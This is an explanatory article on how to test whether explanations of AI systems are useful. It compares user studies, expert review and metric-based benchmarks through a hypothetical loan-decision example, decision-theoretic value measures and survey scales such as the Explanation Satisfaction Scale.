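# How to evaluate whether explanations of AI systems are useful: user studies, expert review and benchmarks compared

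## What an explanation of an AI system is, and three ways to test one

An explanation of an AI system is information, beyond the system's output, meant to help people understand the system's behaviour. It can be a heatmap over an X-ray, a list of the factors behind a credit score, or a paragraph in which a language model explains its own answer. The field that develops such explanations is called explainable AI (XAI).

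Explanations of early AI systems were usually easy to produce. MYCIN, a research program of the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, could list the hand-written rules that had contributed to a diagnosis. Modern machine-learning models instead rely on internal numbers set by training, often millions of them, and even their engineers cannot tell from those numbers why a given input led to a given output. Some models, such as a one-page scoring sheet, are still small enough to read. For the rest, people usually apply a separate method to the finished model to produce an explanation. That method can be wrong even when the model is right, so explanations need their own tests.

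### One loan decision, explained several ways

At a hypothetical lender, a model estimates each applicant's risk of default, and a loan officer uses the estimate to help decide whether to approve the loan. The average estimate is 12%, but one applicant gets 30%, and the officer wants to know why.

A feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a weighted sum that approximates the model near the original input. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which divides the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output among the features, averaging each feature's contribution over every order in which the features could become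 known.

The averaging matters because features interact. Suppose only income and existing debts count at the hypothetical lender. Learning the applicant's income first moves the estimate from 12% to 18%, and learning the debts then moves it to 30%. If the debts come first, they move the estimate to 22%, and income then moves it to 30%. Income therefore gets the average of 6 and 8 points, which is 7, and debts get the average of 12 and 10, which is 11. These add up to 18 points, the difference between this applicant's estimate and the average.

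For images, the scores are shown as colours. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Grad-CAM, which makes a heatmap of the regions that counted most in an image classifier's decision. The lender would come across Grad-CAM only if a model also judged photographs, such as those of the houses that borrowers offer as security.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the result, usually the smallest one the method can find. For example, if the applicant's income had been 300 euros a month higher, the model would have put them below the lender's limit. An explanation by example might instead show the loan officer five earlier applicants with similar files and what happened to their loans. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, call explanations by example "prototypes",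 a term they also use for the training records that most influenced the model.

If the lender's model is a language model, it can also produce a self-explanation, an account of its own answer in ordinary prose. Its step-by-step reasoning text also counts as a self-explanation. Such text is easy to read, but it is another output of the same system and is not guaranteed to match the computation behind the risk estimate. Other researchers look inside the network for internal features, patterns of activity that correspond to some concept. They often use a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks the activity down into many patterns, only a few of which are active at once. For the hypothetical applicant, this method might show that a pattern associated with missed payments was strongly active.

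Research and practice favour different kinds of explanation. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) found in *Position* that 31% of recent explainability papers at three large machine-learning conferences dealt with concept-based explanations, the group that includes sparse autoencoders, against 18% for feature attribution. They also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods in a project, of whom 70.6% had used feature attribution and 11.8% had used mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations. The sample is small and mostly academic, but it suggests that someone testing explanations today will more often than not be testing attributions.

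### Faithfulness, plausibility, trust and usefulness

People value explanations for several qualities, and it is easy to mistake a test of one for a test of another. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Trust is an attitude towards the system. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a mixture of confidence in a model's accuracy, comfort with using it, and willingness to let it decide. Usefulness is how much an explanation improves a specified person's performance on a specified task.

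An explanation can look absurd and still be faithful to the model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. When they applied LIME to one prediction, the words with high scores included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned an accident of the data. The implausible explanation was useful because it exposed a flaw that made the model unfit to deploy.

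The reverse case, a plausible explanation that does not reflect how the model works, is harder to notice. Nauta and colleagues cite an earlier finding that heatmaps for image classifiers can closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a routine that traces outlines in a picture without using the classifier at all. A viewer who sees a bird outlined in bright colours may well take the outline for the reason the model classified the image as a bird. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a sensible-looking heatmap can mean that the model and the explanation method both work, or that both have failed. An odd-looking one can mean that either has failed, and the viewer cannot tell which.

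An explanation can increase trust without being useful. Dembinsky and colleagues cite experimental work in which people accepted predictions more readily when an explanation came with them, often without examining the explanation. In *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Speith and Langer (2023) suggest that the mere presence of an explanation makes the output appear justified. Suppose officers at the hypothetical lender follow the model more often once a bar chart accompanies each estimate, and follow it just as willingly when it is wrong. The explanation would do well on a trust questionnaire even though the lender was making worse loans.

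A faithful explanation is not necessarily useful either. Moshkovitz and colleagues point to counterfactuals that describe the model's decision boundary perfectly but recommend changing something no one can change, such as age. They also mention a heatmap that correctly marks a breast lesion the radiologist had already found but adds no information about the diagnosis or what to do next.

It is less settled whether an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Moshkovitz and colleagues treat faithfulness as necessary in most cases, but they allow an exception where the user only has to decide whether to rely on a particular output. That exception seems right. Suppose a self-explanation at the hypothetical lender cites a monthly salary of 1,900 euros, and the officer can see that the payslip shows 2,900. The officer has caught an error, whatever the model computed. But an auditor who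 wants to know whether the model penalises certain postcodes could use the same explanation only if it were faithful. Whether an explanation needs to be faithful therefore depends on the person and the task, which is a good reason to specify both before choosing a test.

### Three families of test

Researchers can test an explanation of an AI system in three ways. In user studies, they ask users what they think through questionnaires and interviews, or run experiments that record users' decisions with and without an explanation. In expert review, people with special knowledge of the subject, the model or interface design judge the explanations. The third way needs no participants and scores explanations with a formula, called a metric. Metrics are usually applied as part of a benchmark, which is a fixed set of models, data and metrics used to compare explanation methods. The three approaches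 sometimes give different results for the same explanations.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed the scheme that most of the literature uses to sort tests of explanations. The scheme's three categories range from the most specific and expensive tests to the most general and cheapest.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation in real work. Professionals such as doctors or loan officers use it to do their usual task, or a shortened version, and the researcher measures how well they do. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline: how much explanations written by humans help other people with the same task. Such studies are slow and specific to one setting. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of research on language processing, reports that they are rare in that field for these reasons.

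Human-grounded evaluation uses human participants but simplifies the task so that lay people can do it. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, or say how the input would have to change to alter the output. In forward simulation, they predict the model's output from the input and the explanation. A prediction is correct if it matches the model's output, even when that output is wrong.

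Functionally-grounded evaluation judges an explanation by a formal proxy for quality, such as how few features it contains, instead of testing it with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it mainly after experiments with people have validated the type of model or the measure. On this view, a brevity score is meaningful only if someone has shown that brief explanations help. Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept functionally-grounded evaluation when a method is immature or experiments on people would be unethical.

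The scheme sorts by how much human involvement a test has, and expert work falls apart under it. The hypothetical lender could use expertise in several ways:

| Test at the hypothetical lender | Family | Category in the 2017 scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officers decide applications with and without explanations | Users | Application-grounded |
| Members of the public predict the model's output | Users | Human-grounded |
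| A senior credit analyst reads 50 explanations and marks the unsound ones | Expert review | No clear place: a real expert, but no lending decision |
| A program compares attributions with a list of risk factors that analysts drew up in advance | Benchmark built on expert judgement | Functionally-grounded |
| A program removes the highest-scored factor and records how far the estimate moves | Benchmark | Functionally-grounded |

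The officers and the analysts all know lending, yet the scheme puts them in different rows or leaves them out. Later writers have not settled where experts belong. Dembinsky and colleagues adapt the scheme to put experts and lay people together under the human-grounded heading, while Nauta and colleagues list agreement with domain knowledge among the methods that need no user study.

Speith and Langer instead sort tests by what they examine, which may be the information in the explanation, the understanding a person gains from it, or the goals behind it, such as better joint performance. They combined this with the older division between tests with and without people, and used both to sort methods from an earlier review. They found no test without people that measured whether an explanation served its goal. Nauta and colleagues list a near-exception, simulated user studies on artificial data,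 but cite only two papers that used one.

### How often researchers use each

Nauta and colleagues searched the titles of papers from twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 and read the 312 that introduced a new explanation method. A third (33%) offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked right, while 58% applied a quantitative test and 22% ran a user study. Domain experts took part in 23% of the user studies, or about 5% of all the papers. The share of papers with quantitative tests rose slightly over the period, while the share with user studies stayed near a fifth. In 73 papers, the quantitative tests covered only one property, often plausibility, which is agreement with what people already believe.

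A much lower figure has since circulated from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025). The researchers worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a large database of publications. They then searched titles and abstracts for terms that suggest testing with people, which left 253 papers. They set aside 16 as off topic, read the other 237, and found that 128 had tested their explanations with people, or 0.7% of the original total.

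The 0.7% is very probably too low. The search required a word such as "human" or "user" next to one such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview", and "study" was not on the list. A paper whose abstract mentioned a "user study" but used none of the other phrases would have been counted as untested without anybody reading it. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. The 22% in the older review is about thirty times their figure, though it comes from selective conferences and not from everything in Scopus. Their count within the 237 papers is more reliable, because people read those papers. Of the 237, 109 (46%) mentioned human testing or feedback but did not test the explanations with anyone. Of the 128 that did, 13 did not report how many people took part.

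In the newest count, Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. About 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness and 11% claimed a user study. The language model did not check these claims, and the researchers verified only 25 of its answers by hand, agreeing with 88% of them. In smaller samples from a computer-vision and a language-processing conference in 2025, the share with user studies was just under 20%. The conferences differ too much from those in the older review to show whether user studies have become more or less common. The count excluded human-computer interaction venues, where user studies are more common.

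None of these counts has a separate category for expert review, so its frequency in published work is unknown. The survey of 34 users of explanation methods gives some indication. To evaluate the correctness of their explanations, 44.1% had compared them with expert knowledge, 35.3% had used quantitative metrics, and 11.8% had run a user study. Almost a quarter had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation was a difficulty that 44.1% reported in their project.

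## Stating what the explanation is for and how much it could help

The claim that an explanation "helps loan officers" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which decision should improve or what the officers would have had instead. For the hypothetical lender, a testable version would be that, when deciding whether to approve or decline an application, officers who see the model's warning with a feature attribution earn the lender more per application than officers who see only the warning. This version specifies the person, the decision, the possible actions and the comparison. It still needs pay-offs, since earnings can't be compared until the lender has said how much a default costs relative to what a good loan brings in.

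Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) define these ingredients formally in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*. A decision problem has an uncertain state of the world (such as whether an applicant will default), a set of actions, and a scoring rule that assigns a number to each combination of action and state. It also has a probability distribution that links what the person sees to the state.

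Hullman and colleagues argue that participants need this information as much as the researcher does. In their example, people see a flight's details and a model's prediction of whether it will run late, then decide whether to book. They know that each wrong decision costs them 50 cents and that the model is right 80% of the time, but not how often flights run late. Suppose the people who also see explanations follow wrong predictions more often. The researcher may want to call this overreliance, but even a perfectly rational participant could not have worked out when to follow the model. Hullman and colleagues looked at 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those had given participants a well-defined problem in at least one condition.

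This strict standard applies to claims that people reasoned badly. A lender that only wants to know whether loan officers earn more with explanations can compare officers who get them with officers who don't, without telling anyone the default rate.

### Different goals need different tests

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, list six goals that an explanation can serve: improving the model, assessing what it can do, supporting decisions, adapting one's control of the system, learning about the subject, and auditing the model. They leave out contesting a decision, which is the goal a declined applicant is most likely to have. Five goals at the hypothetical lender would lead to five different tests:

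| Goal | Person | Choice | Good result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding a case | Loan officer | Approve or decline | Profit on the loans | Model's warning alone |
| Catching the model's errors | Loan officer | Accept or override the warning | Wrong warnings overridden, right ones kept | Model's warning alone |
| Contesting a decision | Declined applicant | Appeal or not, and on what ground | Mistaken refusals reversed, few hopeless appeals | Refusal letter without reasons |
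| Debugging | Engineer | Which change to make to the model | Accuracy of the changed model on new applications | Error statistics alone |
| Auditing | Compliance officer | Which fault to report, if any | The real fault named | Inputs and outputs alone |

An explanation can make people worse at catching a model's errors without making their decisions less accurate overall. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave people a model's answers to three kinds of question. On two of them, beer reviews and law-school admission questions, explaining the model's preferred answer made people less accurate when the model was wrong and more accurate when it was right, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Measuring only overall accuracy would therefore miss the harm to error-catching.

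People also want different qualities in an explanation depending on their goal. Liao and colleagues asked 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 crowd workers to rate the importance of twelve qualities on a five-point scale. Completeness averaged 4.28 for auditing and 3.34 for decision support. Ease of understanding was the top-rated quality for assessing what a model can do, at 4.24, but averaged 3.60 for auditing. The experts' ratings did not differ significantly between loan evaluation and the four other applications in the survey, but with about seven experts per application, the survey could have detected only a large difference. Participants rated what they expected to need, which may not be what would help them.

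Evaluators can easily make the list of actions too narrow. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about how they would work with an AI recommendation, and catalogued 60 kinds of action. Many took place away from the screen, such as consulting a colleague or sharing the reasons for a decision. Most mentions were of changes in thinking (2,190), compared with 270 of actions in the outside world and 200 of actions within the system.

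If the hypothetical officers can only tick "approve" or "decline", the evaluation may miss the benefit of an explanation that prompts a call to the applicant's employer. The lender could add "ask for more information" as an action with its own cost. To capture changes of mind, it could ask each officer for a probability of default and score the answer with a proper scoring rule, such as squared error. Under a proper scoring rule, officers can't expect to do better than by reporting what they believe.

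### The most that anyone could gain

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) value an explanation by how much it improves decisions. Their calculation starts with the best score possible without seeing any explanation or individual cases.

The hypothetical lender approves its safest applicants automatically and sends the rest to loan officers. Of the applications that reach the officers, 20% would end in default if approved. A repaid loan scores +1, a default scores −3, and a declined application scores 0. Approving everyone yields an average of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.20 per application, and declining everyone yields 0, so the best average score without case information is 0.20.

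Now the model flags 30% of the applications, and half of the flagged loans would default. Out of 100 applications, the flagged group has 15 good loans and 15 bad ones, and the unflagged group has 65 good and 5 bad. Approving a flagged application loses 1 on average, so the best policy is to decline the flagged applications and approve the rest. That yields an average of 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.50 per application.

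The file contains more than the flag conveys. Assume that someone who made the best possible use of the full file would reach 0.56. In symbols, with *a* for the action, *s* for the state, *x* for the file, *u* for the pay-off and E for the average over cases:

R₀ = maxₐ E[u(a, s)] = 0.20

Rₓ = E[ maxₐ E[u(a, s) | x] ] = 0.56

The formulas take the maximum at different points. R₀ uses the best single action for all applications, while Rₓ uses the best action for each file after the decision-maker has read it. Guo and colleagues call the difference, Rₓ − R₀, the theoretic value of explanation, and here it is 0.36. Perfect foresight would yield 0.80, but that is the wrong upper limit because some applicants with spotless files lose their jobs, and approving their loans was a good decision despite the bad outcome.

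The theoretic value is a check on the task and is the same for every explanation method, since no explanation appears in the formula. If reading the file could hardly improve on treating everyone alike, no explanation of individual cases has much to offer, and the lender can skip the study. Guo and colleagues suggest judging this value against R₀, which is less sound. Adding 1 to every pay-off would change no decision and leave the theoretic value at 0.36, but its ratio to R₀ would fall from 180% to 30%.

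The calculation also requires knowing how each loan turned out, which nobody observes for applicants the lender declined. Test cases will mostly come from loans it granted, which are probably safer than applications overall.

### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the input and the output is worth nothing to an ideal reasoner who already has both. Write *y* for the flag and *z* for the explanation. Once *x* and *y* are fixed, *z* can take only one value, so learning it cannot change the probability of default:

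p(s | x, y, z) = p(s | x, y)

With the same probabilities, the reasoner takes the same action and gets the same score. The flag doesn't change the probabilities either, because the model computed it from the file. The ceiling stays at 0.56 with or without the explanation and the flag. Random sampling inside a method such as LIME doesn't change this, because random noise carries no information about whether an applicant will repay.

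The ideal reasoner in this proof knows exactly how loan files relate to defaults across the whole population, which no loan officer does. The model has learned some of these relationships from past loans, and an explanation can convey part of them. Anyone who expects explanations to help is therefore assuming that people fall short of the ideal, and Guo and colleagues describe several ways they might.

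Some people read the file without taking in all its details. Debts contributed 11 points to the applicant's 30% risk estimate, and an officer who skimmed forty pages could have missed them. A feature attribution would direct the officer to the right page. Other people know the facts but make poor decisions, and an explanation may help them judge whether the model's output is right. It helped the officer who noticed that a self-explanation had misquoted a salary, even though the file already contained the correct payslip.

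Someone who doesn't know how debts or the model's flags relate to default cannot judge an attribution. To help that person, the explanation would have to state the chance of default or the chance that the flag is right. So a new recruit at the lender might get nothing from a chart that helps a colleague with ten years' experience.

Guo and colleagues compare explanation methods before a user study by calculating what an ideal reasoner could achieve from the explanation alone. They tested this on a decision about an invasive test based on chest X-rays, where the theoretic value was about 0.12. Similar past cases, used as explanations, contained more information about the disease than LIME or SHAP scores, but all three fell well short of 0.12. The researchers warn that this ranking may not match how much each method helps people.

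### What the officers gain

Suppose the officers reach 0.38 with the file and the flag, and 0.42 when they also see explanations. The difference, 0.04, is the behavioural value of the explanation, which may be negative if officers do worse with explanations. The lender can estimate this value by giving explanations to a random half of its officers.

Guo and colleagues place the human-complementary value between the theoretic and the behavioural value. It measures the information in the file that people's decisions do not already reflect. To calculate it, they imagine an ideal reasoner who sees only the decisions officers made without explanations, and call that reasoner's score a calibrated human benchmark (Rₕ below). This benchmark can be higher than the officers' own score. For example, if the officers declined applicants so readily that lending to the declined group would have been profitable,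 the ideal reasoner would approve that group as well.

This does not happen at the hypothetical lender. Approving everyone yields 0.20 and the applications the officers approved yield 0.38, so the ones they declined would have yielded −0.18. The ideal reasoner can do no better than copy the officers, so Rₕ is also 0.38.

| Quantity | Formula | Hypothetical lender |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | Rₓ − R₀ | 0.56 − 0.20 = 0.36 |
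| Human-complementary value | Rₓ − Rₕ | 0.56 − 0.38 = 0.18 |
| Behavioural value | Score with explanations − score without | 0.42 − 0.38 = 0.04 |

The explanation achieves 0.04 of the possible 0.18, or 22%. Without that comparison, the lender would not know whether 0.04 was close to the maximum or only a small part of it.

Officers with explanations score 0.42, which is lower than the 0.50 a clerk would score by declining every flagged application without opening the file. An earlier paper, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), measures how much teamwork could add over the better of the human and the AI working alone. If the officers score below 0.50 without the flag, teamwork could add at most 0.06. The lender should therefore compare the explanation with a one-line instruction to follow the flag, as well as with no explanation.

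Hullman and colleagues distinguish four mistakes that can lose people the rest of the possible benefit. The officers may start from a wrong idea of how common defaults are, misread the screen, read it correctly but adjust their estimate too little, or choose the wrong action for the risk they have estimated. With these pay-offs, a loan breaks even at a 25% risk of default, so an officer who correctly puts an applicant's risk at 30% and still approves the loan has made the last mistake. A reminder of the pay-offs might fix that, but a better chart will not.

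### Two studies reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied their measures to two published experiments. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), Lai and Tan asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People working alone were right 51.1% of the time, barely better than chance, while the classifier was right 87% of the time. People's accuracy was 61.9% when they saw the classifier's answer and 72.5% when they also saw a heatmap of the words the classifier weighted most heavily.

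In the reanalysis, heatmaps had a behavioural value of 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.13), and similar reviews shown as examples had a value of 0.08. Heatmaps that highlighted words at random had a value of 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10). These are placebo explanations, since they contain no information about why the classifier gave its answer.

Guo and colleagues attribute most of the explanations' potential in this task to helping people use information in the review. The random heatmaps suggest a simpler reason for much of the gain. The classifier was far more accurate than the participants, so anything that made them follow it more often would have raised their accuracy. Lai and Tan found that people followed the classifier in 78.7% of cases with real heatmaps and 73.4% with random ones, both significantly more than with the answer alone. A sentence giving the classifier's accuracy, with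 no explanation, brought people to 74.6%. The real heatmaps may have added something beyond the effect of the random ones, but probably much less than 0.10.

The other reanalysis used the book and beer reviews from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people judged whether a review was positive. Bansal and colleagues had chosen cases on which the model was right 84% of the time, about as often as people were, and every comparison group saw the model's confidence. No type of explanation changed accuracy by more than 0.02. For beer reviews, explaining both possible answers lowered accuracy by 0.02, with an interval that excluded zero. Guo and colleagues calculated that most of the explanations added almost no information to people's unaided decisions, and they say the framework would have predicted the result.

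This prediction was made after the result was known, and the fake-review study shows why it would not always work. In that study, a placebo that gave an ideal reasoner no information about the classifier still shifted people's responses by 0.07. Information values limit how much an explanation can help someone who uses it well, but they do not predict how people will respond to it.

The ceilings in both reanalyses are also approximate. No two reviews are identical, so an ideal reasoner that saw the full text could recognise every review and score perfectly. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues sorted similar reviews into groups and showed the reasoner only each review's group. Participants read the full text, which may contain clues that the grouping removed, so their true ceiling could be higher.

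### An audit without human auditors

The framework also applies to tasks other than decisions about cases. In their last demonstration, Guo and colleagues trained one small language model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones. The auditor had to say which kind of model had produced a given text. The explanations briefly described the one to five most important internal features, found with a sparse autoencoder. Benchmarks with planted behaviours use a similar design on a larger scale.

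An ideal reasoner gained no further information after three features. The auditor's accuracy did not change with one or two features, but rose by 0.02 with three, 0.03 with four and 0.04 with five. Guo and colleagues conclude that the auditor used only part of the information and might do better with training.

The auditor, however, was a language model, Qwen3-14B, standing in for a person, and it had also written the feature descriptions. The demonstration shows that the calculation works for an audit, but it is no evidence that feature descriptions help human auditors. Researchers often justify such substitutions with partial evidence that language models are similar to people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) argues that this evidence cannot rule out systematic bias in the models' answers, and that the practice is unsuitable for research meant to confirm a claim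 about people. Using a simulated auditor to rehearse a study is more defensible, for example to find out before recruiting anyone that a fourth feature adds no information.

### Unknown pay-offs, private knowledge and fairness

The lender may not know what a default really costs. The value of its flag depends heavily on the answer:

| Loss on a default | Best score without the flag | Best score with it | Value of the flag |
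|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Guo and colleagues deal with this by repeating the calculation for every risk level at which a decision-maker might switch from one action to the other, and taking the worst result. The worst result for the lender's flag is zero, because approving everyone is as good as any policy that uses the flag if a default costs 1 or less, and declining everyone is as good if it costs 13 or more. A narrower range is more informative. If the lender is sure that a default costs between 2 and 5 times what a good loan earns, the flag is worth at least 0.15.

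Officers may also know things that are not in the file, perhaps from meeting the applicant. The ceiling of 0.56 would then be too low. To check this, Guo and colleagues propose giving an ideal reasoner both the file and the officers' decisions, and seeing whether the score rises. If it rose to 0.59, the officers would have to know something that the file leaves out. The true ceiling could be higher still, because an "approve" or "decline" reveals little of what an officer knows.

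*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) uses the same kind of comparison to measure both what a model adds to people's decisions and what people add to the model's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) concludes that a model used as an assistant should usually be judged by the joint value of its information and the person's, rather than by its value on its own. An explanation that shows officers when a case is beyond the model's competence could therefore be worth more than one that gives them more information about the applicant, if it leads them to use their own knowledge.

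Fairness to the applicant is harder to include in the pay-offs. When the lender follows its flag, it declines 15 people in every 100 who would have repaid, and gives each of these refusals a pay-off of zero. It could add a penalty for wrongly refusing someone, and if that penalty were above 2, the best policy would be to approve flagged applicants too. But the score would still be the same whether the 15 came from all over the city or from a single postcode, because the pay-offs apply to one application at a time. The lender has to examine the whole set of decisions to detect that difference.

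The framework requires a fact that is uncertain when the person decides and that the researcher can later establish, so it does not cover some reasons for explaining a decision. For example, an applicant may be owed reasons for a refusal even if those reasons will not change what anyone does.

Contesting a loan refusal does fit, because the applicant is the decision-maker and is uncertain whether the file contains an error. But the applicant and the lender want different things. An explanation that discouraged appeals might save the lender money and deprive applicants of loans they should have had, so its value would be positive or negative depending on whose pay-offs the researcher used.

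## Surveys and interviews: asking people what they think of an explanation

The hypothetical lender's pay-offs show whether loan officers decide better with an explanation, but not whether the officers understood it, why some of them ignored it, or whether a declined applicant felt fairly treated. The direct way to learn these things is to ask the people involved. In a survey, many people answer the same fixed questions, usually by rating how much they agree with a statement, while in an interview a few people answer in their own words. Both methods collect self-reports, which are good evidence of how people feel about an explanation but much weaker evidence of how much it helps them.

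### Planning a survey

The lender should decide which opinion to measure before writing any questions, because "trust" and "understanding" can refer to several different opinions.

| Opinion | Statement an officer might rate |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | "This explanation has enough detail." |
| Perceived understanding | "I understand how the model arrives at its estimates." |
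| Trust in the system | "I can rely on the model's warnings." |
| Trust in the explanation | "These are the real reasons for the warning." |

These opinions can move in opposite directions. An officer who learns that the model marked an applicant down for a misspelt street name may be satisfied with the explanation and believe it, but trust the model less.

A rating scale combines the answers to several statements about the same opinion into one score, which is more reliable than the answer to a single question. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) point out that many researchers measure trust with one question or with a questionnaire they wrote themselves, so nobody can compare the results across studies. Others change the wording of an established scale, for example from "the system" to "the artificial intelligence", but rarely check whether it still measures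 the same thing.

Before rating an explanation, officers should answer one or two factual questions about it, such as which factor raised this applicant's estimate the most. An officer who answers incorrectly is rating an explanation they have misread. The lender should report those ratings separately rather than discard them, because officers will misread explanations at work too.

The ratings also need a comparison. The lender could randomly divide its officers into three groups: one sees only the model's warning, one sees the warning with a feature attribution, and one sees the warning with a placebo explanation, such as "The model calculated this estimate from the information in the application." The placebo should be about as long as the real explanation and appear in the same place. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) used a similar control in a fact-checking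 experiment with 208 crowd workers. Instead of an explanation, the control group read a text that only restated the system's verdict and how certain it was.

Officers who see no explanation can't rate one, so a satisfaction score can only compare the real explanation with the placebo. All three groups can rate their trust in the system. Scharowski and colleagues stress that distrust is the right response to an untrustworthy system, so the lender could also show some officers the same kind of explanation for a deliberately bad model. If those officers trust the system just as much, the explanation is not helping officers tell a good model from a bad one.

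### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they understand the system being explained. It includes a scale of eight statements that people rate from 1 to 5 after working with the system. Two of the statements are that the explanation "has sufficient detail" and that it "is useful to my goals". The last two are about whether the explanation shows how accurate the system is and whether it lets the user judge when to trust it.

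The last two statements matter most for a loan officer who has to catch the model's errors. An explanation that scored 5 on the other six statements and 1 on these two would still average 4, so the lender should look at the answers to each statement as well as the average.

There is little evidence that the scale works. Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers whether each of nine candidate statements was essential, useful or unnecessary. They dropped the only unfavourable statement, about irrelevant details, because many respondents found it confusing. They report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86 out of a maximum of 1. This statistic measures how consistently people answer the different statements in a scale, but here it apparently comes from the same 35 researchers' opinions of the statements, not from users rating explanations.

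Eight volunteers then rated good and deliberately bad explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone navigation. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The scale's eight statements are worth up to 5 points each, for a maximum of 40, so the volunteers must have used a different version. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that their scale is valid, but the test shows at most that a similar scale can distinguish a careful explanation from one with gaps and errors. They later published a journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023).

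*Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) reports lower consistency for the same scale, with an alpha of 0.746, which is still adequate. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024), which proposes a rival questionnaire, notes that only pilot tests had checked whether Hoffman's scale measures satisfaction and nothing else. The alternatives are not obviously better. The ten-statement System Causability Scale, another prominent choice, was validated only in one small medical pilot.

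Researchers also continue to reword the statements. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), for example, participants rated explanations of "how the trained model works". The scale is therefore safest for comparing two explanations within one study. An average of 3.9 has no fixed meaning and can't be reliably compared with a 3.6 from another study.

### A trust scale that needs two scores

The most widely used trust questionnaire in research on people and AI was published in 2000 by Jian, Bisantz and Drury for automation in general. It has seven favourable statements, such as "The system is dependable", and five unfavourable ones, such as "I am wary of the system". Jian, Bisantz and Drury treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, so many researchers reverse the scores for the unfavourable statements and average all twelve.

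Scharowski and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 1,485 people, who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and rated both. The answers fitted two separate qualities, trust and distrust, acceptably well, but did not fit a single scale. Earlier work on automation had found the same. An officer can think the lender's model is usually right and still be wary of it. If that officer gives 6 out of 7 to every statement, favourable and unfavourable, the combined score is 4.3, almost the same as the 4 of a colleague who has no opinion and gives the middle answer every time. The lender should therefore report separate averages for trust and distrust.

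Some statements in trust questionnaires suit AI poorly. Hoffman and colleagues object that nobody has explained what it would mean for a machine to have "integrity". They also recommend measuring trust repeatedly, for instance after individual cases and again at the end, because it changes as people see the system succeed and fail.

### Running interviews

Interviews should include people who will use the explanation and people the decisions affect. For *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 hospital staff to try a tool that forecasts how many nurses a ward will need and suggests changes to the shift plan. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants, and four were nurses who work the shifts that others plan. The lender would want to interview new and experienced loan officers, and some declined applicants.

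*An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)* (2024) reviewed user studies and found that researchers commonly recruit people from online panels to stand in for the intended users. Although these participants can point out a confusing chart, they can't tell when an explanation omits something a loan officer always checks.

In a think-aloud session, participants work through realistic cases and say what they are looking at and thinking. The interviewer says little except to remind them to keep talking, and asks about their reasons only after the task, because having to justify a choice can change it.

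A few sessions of this kind can reveal a flaw in a larger study while there is still time to fix it. Warren and colleagues held five before their fact-checking experiment, each lasting about an hour. Participants had to decide whether a claim was true, and the first three sessions showed that they often read the evidence and ignored the AI system and its explanations. With that task, the experiment would have tested how well people read documents. The researchers therefore changed the choice to "Use AI Prediction" or "Do more research" and added a time limit of five minutes per claim.

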